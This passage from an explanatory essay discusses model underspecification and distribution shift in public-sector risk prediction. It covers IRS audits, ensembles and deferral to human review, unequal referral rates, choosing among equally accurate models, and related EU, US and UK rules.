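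The 0.4% average error therefore makes the method look more accurate than it is. Combining that error with the standard deviation gives a typical miss of about 31%, compared with 19% for always choosing the highest predictions and 10% for adding some random audits. Henderson and colleagues still prefer an unbiased method, because the IRS wants estimates that aren't consistently too high or too low. Their preference makes more sense with more audits. With 15,000 audits instead of 600, the standard deviation would fall to roughly 6 points, while the 16.4% error from choosing only the highest predictions might not shrink.

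The experiment is weaker evidence that random audits find more tax. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money, although the differences between the last three methods in the table were within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes and yearly changes in the returns led it to audit a varied mix anyway. All the methods also began with two years of random audits, which an agency that had never audited at random would lack.

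The clearer benefit of random checks is that they reveal the base rate. Amsterdam didn't know what share of its welfare applications deserved investigation, so nobody could interpret its model's scores. If the true share was about 7%, about 625 random investigations would have measured it to within 2 percentage points. But about 580 of those applicants would have gone through an investigation that found nothing. The city could have reduced this burden by using lighter checks, provided they still found most problems.

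Random audits also require staff who could be doing other work. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025.

According to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*, the agency also now selects returns for audit using models trained on current returns instead of past audit results. These models can account for new kinds of returns without waiting for audits, but only audits can show whether the returns they select contain errors. The Treasury's inspector general therefore said the IRS should use audit results to monitor and improve the models. Outsiders can check only some of this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at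 the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt as research.

### Stress tests and outside knowledge

An agency has to choose between tied models before recent outcomes can show which is wrong. It can require a model to pass a stress test before accepting it. The agency sets a limit before training, such as an error of no more than 16% in a district left out of the training data, then trains several copies and rejects those that exceed the limit. In the earlier example of five copies with errors of 13%, 15%, 20%, 26% and 33% in a new district, two would pass.

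The agency shouldn't expect the copy with 13% to do equally well elsewhere, because the best of several results is often partly luck. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found that copies of networks that classify medical images often did well on one set of held-out images but badly on a second. An agency therefore needs to keep some cases back for a final check of the copy it chooses. A test in one new district protects only against differences like those in that district, so it doesn't protect against a policy that no district has tried yet.

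Knowledge from outside the records can also rule out models, as clinical studies do for epidemic forecasts. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suggest asking experts which causal relationships should stay the same. In the imaginary court, officials could exclude warrants from the model's inputs. The new warrant policy would then not affect its scores, but excluding warrants would be a mistake if an open warrant does keep people away from court.

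Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped the 78 Catalan systems agree, but they didn't train a comparison set without those requirements. The rule that progress can't worsen a prisoner's score is fair, so it would be worth having even if it had no effect on agreement.

### Averaging models and declining to predict

An ensemble combines several models. If an agency averages the scores of 50 copies of a model, each trained with a different random seed, the result depends less on any one seed. The agency can also accept a prediction only when the copies agree and send the other cases to a person.

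Lockfisch and colleagues tested the second approach on blood cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained 1,500 networks, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which at least one of the 50 disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

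Each ensemble of ten networks gave an answer only if all ten agreed. The table shows the results for one network type, ResNet50.

| Images | Two single networks agree | Two ensembles agree, when the first gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Retinal scans | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 90.0% | 87.9% |

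Lockfisch and colleagues call the ensemble figures conservative, because images on which the second ensemble declined to answer earned no credit. This may explain the fall for breast ultrasounds, where the networks disagreed most. Ensembles were also right more often about the images they did classify. But they repeated errors that all their members shared, as was especially clear with the X-rays. In the imaginary court, all the members of an ensemble would likewise overestimate risk after the text messages.

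Requiring every copy to agree can send many people to human review. If 99% of all possible copies flag a man, ten copies picked at random still have about a 10% chance of disagreeing and referring him. If 93% of copies flag a woman, about half of all ten-copy ensembles will refer her. The random seeds still determine whether a person looks at her case, though no longer whether the computer flags her or clears her. A less strict rule, such as nine out of ten, would refer fewer people but accept more disputed predictions.

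Referring disputed cases to people improves decisions only if people judge those cases better than the models do. Lockfisch and colleagues didn't test this, and say they didn't assess effects on clinical decisions or patients. If an outcome is nearly impossible to predict from the available facts, a caseworker with the same file may do no better than the models, though she may do much better if she can phone the applicant.

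Using a more accurate model can reduce disagreement without referring anyone. On the retinal scans, replacing a small network with a larger one raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points, but the copies went from agreeing fully to disagreeing on about 2% of images. On the X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and agreement hardly changed. Public agencies may rarely be able to use this remedy, because their records often can't support much more accurate predictions.

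### When some groups are referred more often

A rule that refers uncertain cases to human review may affect some groups more than others. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent rearrest, referring everyone whose prediction depended on the choice of model would have sent African Americans to review at about twice the rate of white people. Other studies found different patterns, so an agency has to measure the effect for its own models.

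Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine whether such a rule could be unlawful in the United Kingdom. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when a model predicts a 50% risk and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A limit of 0.9, for example, would catch scores from about 32% to 68%. Entropy can be high even when models agree, as when ten copies all give someone a score of 50%. The legal argument still seems to apply to both kinds of rule, since each treats people differently according to how uncertain their predictions are.

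Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The agency must then show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think withholding uncertain predictions from staff would be hard to defend, because it creates a separate process for some people and discards information. A court could also ask why the agency hadn't tried recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, or a warning.

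They prefer the warning. Staff would see every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. They consider this legally safer but don't claim it leads to better decisions. They cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. An official who sees a favourable but flagged prediction may become more suspicious of the applicant, which would harm the people the flag was meant to protect.

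How much referral disadvantages a person depends on what happens next. A loan applicant may wait weeks for a manual review while others get an answer at once. In criminal justice, as Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge, a human decision is the normal procedure. A defendant with a high score might prefer that the judge never see it. An agency would therefore need to compare groups' waiting times and final decisions as well as their referral rates.

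### Choosing among tied models

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that when many models are equally accurate, an organisation can choose one that treats groups more equally without giving up accuracy. If such a model exists, it is harder for the organisation to claim that it needs a more discriminatory one. Singh and Castillo's search for systems with similar error rates across groups is an example of this approach.

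The agency has to measure the gap between groups on old cases, and a model that treats groups equally there may not do so in use, as Amsterdam found. Searching many models also turns up some whose measured gap is small by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 3 percentage points, and chance moves each measured gap by about 2 points. If these errors were independent, several models would appear to have almost no gap. In practice the errors are related, because the agency tests all the models on the same people, but it should still check the chosen model on new people. These problems are a reason to search carefully, but they hardly justify keeping a model whose gap is large and well established.

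In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, unless the person has a right to a decision made for good reasons. They see a greater wrong when the same arbitrary rule shuts someone out of opportunities everywhere. Suppose ten employers use the same model, which arbitrarily rejects 10% of suitable applicants. Those applicants can't get a job with any of the ten. If the employers use ten unrelated models with the same rejection rate, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is one in ten billion.

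On this view, several agencies might do better to use different tied models than to agree on one. Lockfisch and colleagues reply that medicine may be an exception, because patients are entitled to consistent treatment based on evidence. This argument seems stronger for courts and welfare offices. A defendant can't apply to nine other courts, so a single arbitrary decision can be as final for him as rejection by all ten employers is for a job seeker. Using different models in different counties would not help him, and he could object that a defendant with the same record got a better result in another county.

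The two arguments are compatible. Black, Raghavan and Barocas are concerned with which model to choose, and an agency could choose the fairest one and still owe an explanation to people whose predictions depended on that choice. When there is enough of the better result to go around, the agency can give it to everyone on whom the models disagree, as in Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy. A training course with 200 places can't admit everyone whom some model would select, but the agency could draw lots among the people on whom the models disagree.

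### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for deciding on public benefits or assessing the risk of reoffending. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and suited to the setting where the system will be used. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and measures against harmful feedback if it keeps learning. Article 72 requires the developer to monitor performance after release. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits decisions and reoffending assessments, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

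In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which directed federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards, including for changes in its data or setting. The memorandum covers the IRS but not county courts or state prisons, which run most of the American risk tools discussed here.

British public bodies also have a general duty to consider equality. Sargeant and colleagues cite a case in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The breach did not depend on proof that the software was biased. The duty applies when an agency buys a tool and for as long as the agency uses it, so an agency should ask the supplier how well the scores are calibrated within each group. By contrast, the UK's Data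 (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made fully automated decisions easier to adopt. Most are now lawful by default if people can learn about them, respond, contest them and get a human to intervene.

These rules are better suited to catching distribution shift than underspecification. Article 10 could stop an agency from importing a model trained on a very different population. It couldn't reveal the effect of text messages that a court starts sending after the model is trained. Monitoring could, if the agency compares scores with outcomes, but a plan that tracks only the AUC could meet the wording of the rules and still miss the change.

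None of the rules expressly requires a developer to retrain a model with different seeds and report how often the copies disagree. Article 15 requires consistent performance over the life of one system, but one copy can perform consistently even if another would have flagged different people. The British equality duty could expose the disagreement indirectly if it affects one group more than others, but an agency could comply with all these rules without discovering disagreement that affects groups equally.
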